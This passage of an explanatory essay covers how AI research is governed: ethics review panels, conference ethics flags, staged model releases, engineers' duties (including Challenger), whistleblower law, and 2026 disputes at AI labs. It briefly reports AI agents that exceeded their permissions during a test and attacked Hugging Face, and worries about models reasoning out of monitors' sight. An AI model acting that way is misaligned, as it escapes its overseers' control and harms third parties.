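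In their best example of a useful intervention, a team planned to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The researchers realised the same software could help someone design a poison. They proposed to monitor its use, and the panel encouraged them to do more. They consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided the existing guidance was inadequate, and came back for help. The organisers then began developing a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

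The average grant under review was worth about $400,000, too little to sway a leading AI lab. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a similar review to something else that researchers need, such as permission to hire. In an AI lab, the obvious choice would be computing time for a large training run. Stanford University (2023) claimed that several major technology companies were using its review as a model, but a company could copy the questions without letting reviewers delay a project.

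Review panels would also need to ask different questions. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the concerns from their first year into 14 themes, including bias, privacy and misuse, but none was specifically about capabilities moving ahead of alignment. A panel could add that concern and raise it while researchers could still change their plans.

### From impact statements to ethics flags

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, first required every submission to include a broader impact statement on the work's possible good and bad effects. The statement did not count towards the page limit. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes the official guidance as limited. It also cites research in which authors were unsure how their statements would be assessed and wanted examples to follow.

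*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) reports that studies of the statements found authors varied in how they discussed harms and limitations. Authors had little reason to be frank, since a detailed account of how a method could hurt people might count against the paper.

In 2021, NeurIPS moved to a checklist and introduced ethics guidelines. Of more than 9,000 submissions that year, it accepted several on condition that the authors address ethical concerns, and rejected one on ethical grounds. ICLR, another leading conference, reported screening 190 papers in 2023 that reviewers had flagged for a closer look at their ethics.

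The single rejection could mean that very few papers were unacceptable, or that authors fixed the problems reviewers pointed out. It could also mean that reviewers missed most of the problems or didn't think it was their job to look for them.

### Conference rules in 2026

Authors submitting to NeurIPS must still complete the checklist, but they no longer need a separate section on broader impacts. The NeurIPS handbook (2026) tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harm. This makes it safer for authors to be honest, but it also lets them admit to a problem without having to solve it.

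At NeurIPS, a reviewer or an area chair, who oversees a group of papers, can send a paper to ethics reviewers if they suspect it breaches the conference's code of ethics. NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteers for this role to take up to five papers each, mainly during two weeks in July. Ethics reviewers comment on the risks and suggest changes, but cannot reject papers. The programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, however good its science, but do so only in extreme cases.

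The NeurIPS code of ethics covers discrimination, surveillance, fraud, environmental damage and several other harms. NeurIPS also refuses research whose main purpose is to make weapons more lethal. The code does not list general advances in AI capabilities as a harm. A reviewer might try to raise that concern under the heading of safety, which includes foreseeable injuries from a technology's side effects or misuse. But a paper describing a cheaper way to train large models would probably pass without being flagged, because the method would not endanger anyone in particular.

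Other conferences have similar arrangements. In 2026, ICML, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, let authors write impact statements of any length without counting them toward the eight-page limit for the main paper. ICLR's reviewers can tick a box to request an ethics review. ICLR also publishes every submission with its reviews, including rejected papers, so outsiders can see what happens to flagged work.

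These reviews do not control whether a method spreads. NeurIPS allows authors to post their papers online before review, and many do. If NeurIPS then rejects one of these papers, its authors lose a prestigious publication, but everyone else can already use the result.

### What authors do after a flag

Nishi and colleagues used ICLR's open records to test whether ethics flags change research. They collected nearly 48,000 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with a flag. The yearly count rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, although the conference also grew quickly. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, but this doesn't show that the flags were the reason, because ICLR rejects most papers anyway.

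The researchers then looked for later versions of the rejected and withdrawn papers. They found 446 and compared each with the original, looking for changes related to the reviewer's concern:

| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

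Some of the real changes in the 76 papers were useful. Some authors removed information that identified people, and others added safety tests or restricted access to data.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical matters. Of the three authors who agreed to interviews, one described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared it to a coin flip.

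The study probably somewhat understates the effect of flags, because it leaves out papers that ICLR accepted, where reviewers had the most influence, and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. But some of the 17 per cent may have changed their methods for other reasons. Flags for capabilities would probably change even less. The flags in the study covered subjects such as privacy and fairness, where an author can often fix the problem and keep the paper, whereas an author whose main result was a faster way to build powerful models could not resolve an objection to that speed without giving up the result.

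Authors can avoid addressing an ethics concern by submitting the paper to another venue. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews, because these could reveal who wrote it, so the new reviewers may never learn about the concern. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier concerns confidentially and explain how they responded, so that an independent ethics reviewer can reassess them.

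*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) asked people in computer security research about a more centralised approach, a single ethics board for the field's four leading conferences. They generally liked the idea but expected it to be hard to run. A shared board would make it harder for authors to try one conference after another until nobody objected, but a mistake by the board would affect all four conferences.

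Nishi and colleagues also propose an ethics review before authors submit a full paper, while they can still change their experiments. This would bring conferences closer to the Stanford model, but conferences wouldn't control funding, so a team that didn't need to publish at one could ignore the review.

### GPT-2 and the problem of holding back

Some researchers have gone beyond reviewing papers and withheld results. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in convincing prose. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published a small version and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

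By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had built their own full-size version. They put it online in August, about six months after OpenAI's announcement, and estimated that copying it would cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI had withheld the full-size model but explained enough of the method for others to repeat it. Still, the delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions and work on detecting machine-written text. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

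OpenAI later became much more secretive. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of new language models for the first time since GPT-2. First, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker might achieve. This test was much more thorough than any it had run for GPT-2, and was part of the safety frameworks that labs had adopted since then.

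In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, began keeping most new results internal unless its researchers explicitly decided to release them. It worried that its work on alignment might also help people build powerful AI. It also wanted its staff to be able to think without first asking whether each idea would be safe to share.

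By the end of 2020, MIRI had decided to move away from much of this research because progress had been too slow, and it has since turned mainly to public communication and policy. Outsiders can't judge whether the secrecy prevented any harm because they haven't seen most of the results. The secrecy also gave other researchers little chance to correct the work or build on it.

In 2021, Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, published a white paper called *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It recommended that researchers disclose more about possible harms, that research leaders review those harms earlier and praise people who found them, and that conferences set up a separate review of a paper's risks. Conferences have adopted much of the last recommendation, but they have no control over the earlier review, which depends on the managers who run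 the projects.

### When safety research speeds up capabilities

MIRI's worry applies to ordinary alignment research too. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published a method for using human preferences to train AI systems toward goals that are hard to write down as a formula. People compared pairs of the system's actions, and the system learned to do more of what they preferred.

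OpenAI then used the method to make language models follow instructions. In 2022, it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, says ChatGPT's release appears to have sped up AI development and increased the excitement around it.

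Christiano defended the research in 2023, arguing that it had a fairly small effect on the pace of AI because companies had strong reasons to make their models useful and would soon have found a way to do so. He also saw it as a necessary step towards better alignment methods. His critics think that even a modest acceleration was harmful when alignment was already behind. They disagree about what would have happened without the research, which nobody can observe. A reviewer in 2017 would have had even less evidence, since the experiments involved simulated robots and Atari games.

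In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed that researchers judge safety work by how much it improves safety relative to general capabilities. They drew up a risk analysis sheet for authors to complete alongside a paper. In the first part, authors explain how the work could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, and whether it would still help if people made mistakes or competition was intense. In the next, they look for ways it could speed up general capabilities.

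Suppose a team has found a way to make a chatbot admit when it doesn't know something. The team would explain on the sheet that this lets users tell when to distrust the system. It would also have to consider whether the method made the chatbot generally better at reasoning, planning or following instructions. A chatbot that simply knew more would give fewer false answers, but that would be a capabilities advance. The case for calling the work safety research would be stronger if the chatbot knew no more than before but was more honest about its limits.

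Hendrycks and other researchers later measured this distinction in *Safetywashing* (2024), comparing models' scores on safety tests with their scores on tests of general ability. On many of the safety tests, more capable models also did better. A lab could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model. The comparison gives reviewers firmer evidence than the authors' opinion, but it cannot predict whether other people will later use a method to increase capabilities, as they did with learning from human preferences.

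Like the Stanford statements, the sheets depend on authors to describe their own work fairly. In early versions of the Stanford process, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers responded by requiring a plan to reduce each risk. Authors could easily give the same kind of reassurance in a sheet that leads to no decision. The sheets would be more useful if a reviewer could ask for further tests or advise against publication.

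### Review boards inside AI labs

Wasil and colleagues propose giving that decision to catastrophic risk review boards inside AI labs, made up of people from each lab's safety and security teams. Before the lab published a finding or shared a model, it would complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks. The lab could store sensitive findings in a private repository and record the date to protect the discoverers' claim to credit, as in Szilard's plan of 1939.

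The boards would have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A lab might describe what a model can do but not how it was trained, or share its method only with safety researchers. It might also release weaker versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Wasil and colleagues lean towards caution because publication is hard to reverse. They also cite the unilateralist's curse as a reason not to help the least careful groups catch up.

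Secrecy has drawbacks. Outside researchers find flaws that a lab's own staff miss, but they need access. Labs also publish to attract investors and talented researchers, so a review board that took its job seriously would sometimes cost the company money.

The proposal is in tension with Gan's finding that labs would slow down if they published every capability finding immediately. Wasil and colleagues expect secrecy to weaken the race by reducing the number of groups that can take part. Which effect is larger depends on where the main threat comes from. Withholding methods could help if it comes from reckless groups that are far behind, but if it comes from a few leaders racing one another, secrecy protects the advantage they are competing for.

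A board made up of employees could also block the wrong papers, such as warnings about technology their company is developing. In late 2020, managers at Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models, which Google was developing, or remove the names of its Google authors. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru objected to how Google had handled the review and left the company, though the two sides disputed whether she had resigned or been fired.

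A lab could reduce this danger by limiting the board to withholding technical details that would help someone build or misuse a system. The board could not withhold criticism of the company's products, and an outside member could check that it respected this limit. But even a well-run board would decide only what leaves the lab. The lab could still use a withheld method to train its next model, and might gain a longer lead because nobody else had it.

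### Does publication review come too late?

The main objection to reviewing papers is that the capability already exists by the time anyone writes about it. Nishi and colleagues point out that authors have usually collected their data and finished most of their experiments before they submit. In an AI lab, the model may already be in use. The labs doing the most advanced work also publish less of it, so conference reviewers never see some of it. Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely publishes capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up the field.

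This objection is strongest when the danger comes from the lab that makes the discovery. For example, no conference could have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A review can still help if the danger comes from others copying a method, but it has to happen before the authors post the paper online.

Supporters can reply that these reviews teach researchers to think about harm, and that researchers carry this habit into projects no reviewer will see. The Stanford interviews give this some support. Only about one in 12 interviewees had been through any other structured ethics review. One engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking up bad uses for their technology, because they didn't want to embarrass themselves in front of the panel. A medical researcher said the process had sparked an interest in research ethics.

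Evidence from computer security is less encouraging. In *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), security researchers named review boards as the most common reason they considered ethics during a project, but they rarely said a board had made them think about it deeply. Some appreciated sharing the responsibility or having someone find small flaws in a study. A researcher can also come to treat approval as proof that the work is ethical, which would be a problem in an AI lab too.

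The ICLR results suggest that many authors learn how to satisfy reviewers without changing their research. If the habit were strong, more of them would have kept their concessions after review ended. However, their work was reviewed only after it was finished, when it would have been hard to change. The Stanford researchers still had time to change their plans and needed the panel's approval to get their funding. Timing and incentives may explain the difference between the two groups better than what either learned about ethics.

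None of these studies followed researchers into later jobs, so the claim that the habit lasts is still a reasonable guess. A lasting habit would matter most in labs that publish little, where colleagues may be the only people able to notice a problem. Those colleagues would also need enough influence over the project to act on it.

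## What can an engineer do when a project moves faster than its safety work?

Engineering societies have written down what engineers should do when they think a project is dangerous, and in fields such as construction the law gives some engineers the power to do it. AI staff have similar written duties but much less power. If managers overrule them, they can keep objecting, refuse the work, disclose the danger, sign a letter with colleagues or leave.

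### What the codes require

The National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body for licensed engineers, requires its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement and this endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Engineers may not sign plans that do not meet accepted standards, and if the employer insists, they must tell the authorities and withdraw from the project.

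The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing, revised its own code of ethics in 2018. Members must report signs of risks that could lead to harm, and whistleblowing may be necessary if their leaders do nothing. They should assess the situation carefully before reporting, because a mistaken report can also do harm. If nobody can reliably predict a machine learning system's future risks, people should keep reassessing them while the system is in use, or not deploy it. This guidance is less clear for someone training a model that the lab may never release.

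Both codes also protect employers' secrets. NSPE members need consent to reveal confidential facts unless the law or the code authorises or requires disclosure. ACM members may disclose confidential evidence of a violation, but only to appropriate authorities. An AI researcher may struggle to find such an authority, since few government offices have power over a training run.

### The seal and the licence

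A code has more force when breaking it can end a career. Each American state licenses professional engineers through a board. Candidates typically need to earn an approved degree, gain about four years of experience and pass two exams. Licensed engineers can then put a personal seal on plans to accept responsibility for them. Cities often refuse to permit a large building without sealed plans, so an engineer who withholds the seal can hold up construction, at least until the owner finds another engineer willing to seal the plans.

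The board can also revoke an engineer's licence. In 1981, two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. A design change had doubled the load on a connection, and the engineering firm had approved the drawings without catching this. Missouri revoked the licences of two of the firm's engineers more than four years later. A penalty that comes this late protects the public mainly by making other engineers more careful.

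Most American engineers have no licence, because states generally exempt people who design products for a manufacturer. Software engineers have shown little interest in getting licensed. The national council that writes the licensing exams introduced a software exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in the first five sittings. An AI training run doesn't need a licensed engineer's approval. The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code of ethics, but people don't need to be members to work at an AI lab.

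A government could require a named engineer to put their professional seal on each lab's safety case, which would give that engineer a strong reason to refuse a weak argument. But a licensing board needs an accepted standard to judge the engineer's decision against. A structural engineer can calculate how much weight a steel rod will bear, while AI researchers have no comparable calculation for whether a model will behave as intended.

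### The night before Challenger

Refusing to sign achieves little if a manager can sign instead, as happened on 27 January 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch. Forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing that night. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the NASA contractor that made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings too stiff to seal the joints between the rockets' sections.

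On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol advised against launching if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest previous launch. Hot gas had escaped past a seal on that flight. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected the damage, had warned his managers in writing six months before the call that a seal failure could kill the crew.

NASA's managers challenged the advice. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers pointed out that gas had also escaped on a launch at 75°F, so the cold did not seem to explain the damage. Thiokol's team left the call to talk privately, and Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson argued their case again. Jerald Mason, a senior manager, then told Bob Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and four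 managers agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote.

NASA wanted the launch recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so a vice-president in Utah signed and faxed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard. The NASA officials with the final say over the launch had not heard about the engineers' objection.

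The engineers had better evidence than they presented. All four earlier launches with seals below 65°F had some seal damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones. The discussion that night left out the warm flights without damage, which made the link between cold and damage hard to see.

After years of studying the decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA had gradually come to accept damage to the shuttle's seals, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had broken the rules and knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The design allowed for no damage to the seals, but when hot gas eroded one in 1981, engineers studied it, concluded that the seal still had a safety margin, and let the shuttle fly again. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, and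 people then judged slightly worse damage against the new standard. Engineers who objected the night before the launch had helped to approve earlier flights.

By then, the engineers in effect had to prove that the launch was unsafe, although NASA normally expected proof that it was safe. Boisjoly put more of the blame on the managers who overruled him. His view is compatible with much of Vaughan's account. Years of accepted damage help explain why the warning sounded weak, but the managers still chose to set it aside.

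The same drift could happen at an AI lab if agents kept exceeding their permissions without causing visible harm. OpenAI's staff saw two warnings in about a month before the Hugging Face attack and let the test continue. That is much shorter than the five years Vaughan described, and outsiders don't know whether the staff had come to see such alerts as routine. A lab could guard against this drift by deciding before a test which events will end it, and by requiring anyone who overrides that rule to record the engineers' objections and send them to whoever has the final say.

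Thiokol sidelined both McDonald and Boisjoly after they testified about the launch. Members of Congress objected, and McDonald later led the redesign of the joints, but Boisjoly left the company.

### What the law protects

American employers can usually fire staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so an AI researcher's protection depends on what they do and whom they tell. Many employees of the leading labs work in California, which gives them more protection than most states would.

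| Choice | What it can achieve | Main protection in California |
|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | Stops the work early, if someone with authority agrees | SB 53 for some safety staff; a general state law for reports of suspected lawbreaking |
| Refusal | Delays the work until the lab finds someone else | Strong only if the work would break the law |
| Disclosure | Brings in officials or the public | Good for reports to government, weak for leaks to journalists or outside evaluators |
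| Collective letter | Shows how many staff share a concern | Federal labour law, mainly if the letter concerns working conditions |
| Resignation | Frees someone to criticise the lab | The right to leave and usually to join a competitor, but duties of confidentiality continue |

SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The danger must come from a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, escapes its developer's control, or commits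 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. If the lab punishes the employee and the case goes to court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

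An engineer who makes training faster may see a danger before anyone on the safety team does, but may not count as a covered employee under SB 53. The law also doesn't protect someone who takes the same information to a newspaper. Employees outside the safety team can use California's general whistleblower law, but only to report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, and building a dangerous model may not be one.

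The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who reported a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if nobody had broken a law. It does not appear to have been enacted. Existing federal law helps somewhat. For example, it lets people share trade secrets in confidence with an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. But it wasn't written for dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

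### Letters from staff

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, asked for broader protection in an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

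In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies not to stop people from criticising them over risks, to support open criticism, and to create an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish staff who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. California's SB 53 later provided some of the private channels but not the protection for going public.

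A month earlier, OpenAI had dropped a policy under which departing employees could lose a fortune in shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين* reports that OpenAI released former employees from these agreements unless the promise was mutual. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause.

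In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, AI staff published a much larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with more than 1,100 signatories at launch. They included senior people who could influence the work directly, such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. By September there were 1,386 signatories. One of them, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the leading labs, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

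KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes the letter as a call for a slowdown. The passage that Insider.gr reports is more cautious, and a lab's chief scientist could agree with it and still approve the next training run. In it, the signatories say that society may need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, and that competition makes it hard for one company to do this alone.

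Two earlier campaigns show why a more specific demand can have more effect. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees objected to Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He returned within days. The OpenAI staff made no safety demand, but they showed how much power employees have when most of them threaten to leave together. "Pacing the Frontier" had broad support, but its signatories made no such threat.

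### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he also acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race.

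Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, and he still thought its efforts were sincere. But he objected that no company could develop human-level AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Better safety work inside Anthropic would therefore not have resolved his objection.

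According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI. Hubinger stayed in his job, though he put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down four days after the resignation. The timing suggests that Coxon helped prompt it, but Amodei had already signed the July letter, and the Hugging Face attack had alarmed many people. The resignation may have affected the timing of his call more than his views.

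### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR worked on the investigation with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Balesni had also helped investigate the attack.

All three had been arguing for a safety measure to keep models' reasoning visible. Current models often write out their reasoning, which lets people look for signs of bad behaviour. The researchers worried that models with new designs would do more of this reasoning out of sight. Balesni wrote a proposal for labs to avoid such designs, and modelled it on a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. He says that he had OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company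 secrets before sharing it.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, says security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed them about a week later. Greenblatt, who had worked on the METR investigation as a contractor, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

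OpenAI says that the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In the statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders deny ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. The company has not publicly said what the other violations were.

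The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and call the stated reasons a pretext. Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva (2026). Korbak says OpenAI told him, without giving details or anything in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He points out that talking to METR was his job, and he believes the underlying reason was his warnings about monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

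Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher could break a rule about approved channels while doing work the company had assigned, and managers who disliked the researcher's views could enforce the rule more strictly than usual. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security precaution, but the missing messages leave less evidence for either account.

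SB 53 doesn't list METR as a recipient of protected disclosures, so talking to METR would not by itself be protected. The act might protect Korbak's internal warnings if he reasonably believed they revealed a catastrophic danger and gave them to someone with the right authority.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on a safety team, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Mowshowitz thinks this history justifies scepticism about the company's account of the 2026 dismissals, although it is not evidence about what Wang, Korbak or Balesni did.

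After their dismissal, the three wrote to OpenAI's leadership, asking it to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and set clear rules for how staff may work with safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. In November it signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR, which Korbak and Balesni had feared it would cut off. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same level of access as employees, and that OpenAI appears to be retreating from that promise. One of the four, Apollo Research, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

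Staff may also be less willing to talk. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is in dispute with the company, but whichever side is right, uncertainty about what the three did wrong could be enough to make employees more careful.

### Do resignations remove the most cautious people?

Some people object that when worried researchers quit, they leave the work to colleagues who worry less. OpenAI's experience in 2024 gives this objection some support. The company disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, days after both of its leaders announced they were leaving. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Newsio (2024) reports that OpenAI moved some of the remaining members to other teams.

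Fortune (2024) reports that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of human-level AI fell from about 30 to about 16. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the departures as people "individually giving up". *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that the company also set up a safety committee that included Altman. He was therefore helping to review decisions for which he was ultimately responsible, until he left the committee that September.

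The departure of a few cautious researchers can make a lab much less likely to stop a dangerous test. Suppose 10 of a lab's 100 researchers would stop a test that looked dangerous, and the lab picks five people at random to run it. The chance that the group includes at least one of the 10 is 42 per cent. If five of the 10 leave and their replacements would not stop the test, the chance falls to 23 per cent.

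The example assumes one worried person is enough to stop the test. At Thiokol, several engineers objected on the same night, but managers overruled them. Kokotajlo also described a chilling effect at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the dangers of human-level AI. A lab could keep all its cautious staff and still ignore them, and the 2026 dismissals suggest that people who stay and argue may lose their jobs.

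A researcher who stays at a company can help outside investigators, as Korbak did at OpenAI. He argued internally that METR might not get enough access, then became its main technical contact during the investigation. The evidence he helped to produce influenced another researcher, Coxon, to leave. Coxon called METR's report a moment of alarm for him and resigned days after it came out.

How much is lost when an engineer leaves depends on the job. A pretraining researcher like Coxon takes some expertise away from capabilities work by leaving, although a large lab can probably replace him. A safety researcher who can halt a test or show an evaluator where to look gives up more by leaving, because the replacement may not use that position in the same way. Much less is lost if managers routinely overrule the safety researcher.

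## Do rivals check each other well?

An engineer who criticises a project usually works for the managers who want it to continue. A reviewer from a competing company may understand the technology just as well without working for those managers. But competitors may want to copy what they see, exaggerate a problem to delay a rival, or go easy on a company that will soon inspect them. American nuclear operators have inspected one another for more than 40 years, with mostly good results. The chemical industry tried a weaker version, with mixed results. AI labs have less experience examining one another's models or practices.

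### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but that reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote a warning, which never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

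By the end of the year, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to pass on such warnings and to inspect every nuclear plant in the country. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) takes its title from how people in the industry saw their position. The public didn't distinguish between good and bad operators, so an accident at the worst plant could close the best one.

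INPO has its own permanent staff, and in its early decades many of its leaders came from the US nuclear navy. It also borrows experienced people from the operating companies. About every two years, a team of around 20 spends roughly two weeks at each plant. They watch operators in the control room and in a simulator, follow maintenance crews and interview staff. Some team members do the same jobs at other companies' plants, so they know which shortcuts to look for. The plant's managers have to respond to the findings with a plan, and the next team checks whether it worked.

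INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It cannot fine anyone or shut a reactor, and it keeps its reports confidential so that staff will talk openly. Rees describes how it embarrassed chief executives in front of one another by showing them every company's grade at a private annual meeting. The companies also jointly own an insurer that considers the grades when setting each plant's premiums.

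### Peach Bottom

These pressures were not enough at Peach Bottom, a plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s, but the plant's managers did too little to fix the problems. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down.

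INPO then put pressure on the company's top executives. It judged the managers' recovery plan inadequate, and early in 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote that Peach Bottom was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. The plant did not restart until 1989.

INPO had found the problems years before the shutdown, but the managers could ignore it until the NRC acted. After that, INPO could use its knowledge of the company to explain to the directors and the NRC why replacing a few sleepy operators would not fix the plant. Rees concludes that peer pressure in the industry works partly because everyone knows the NRC can step in.

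### Did the inspections make reactors safer?

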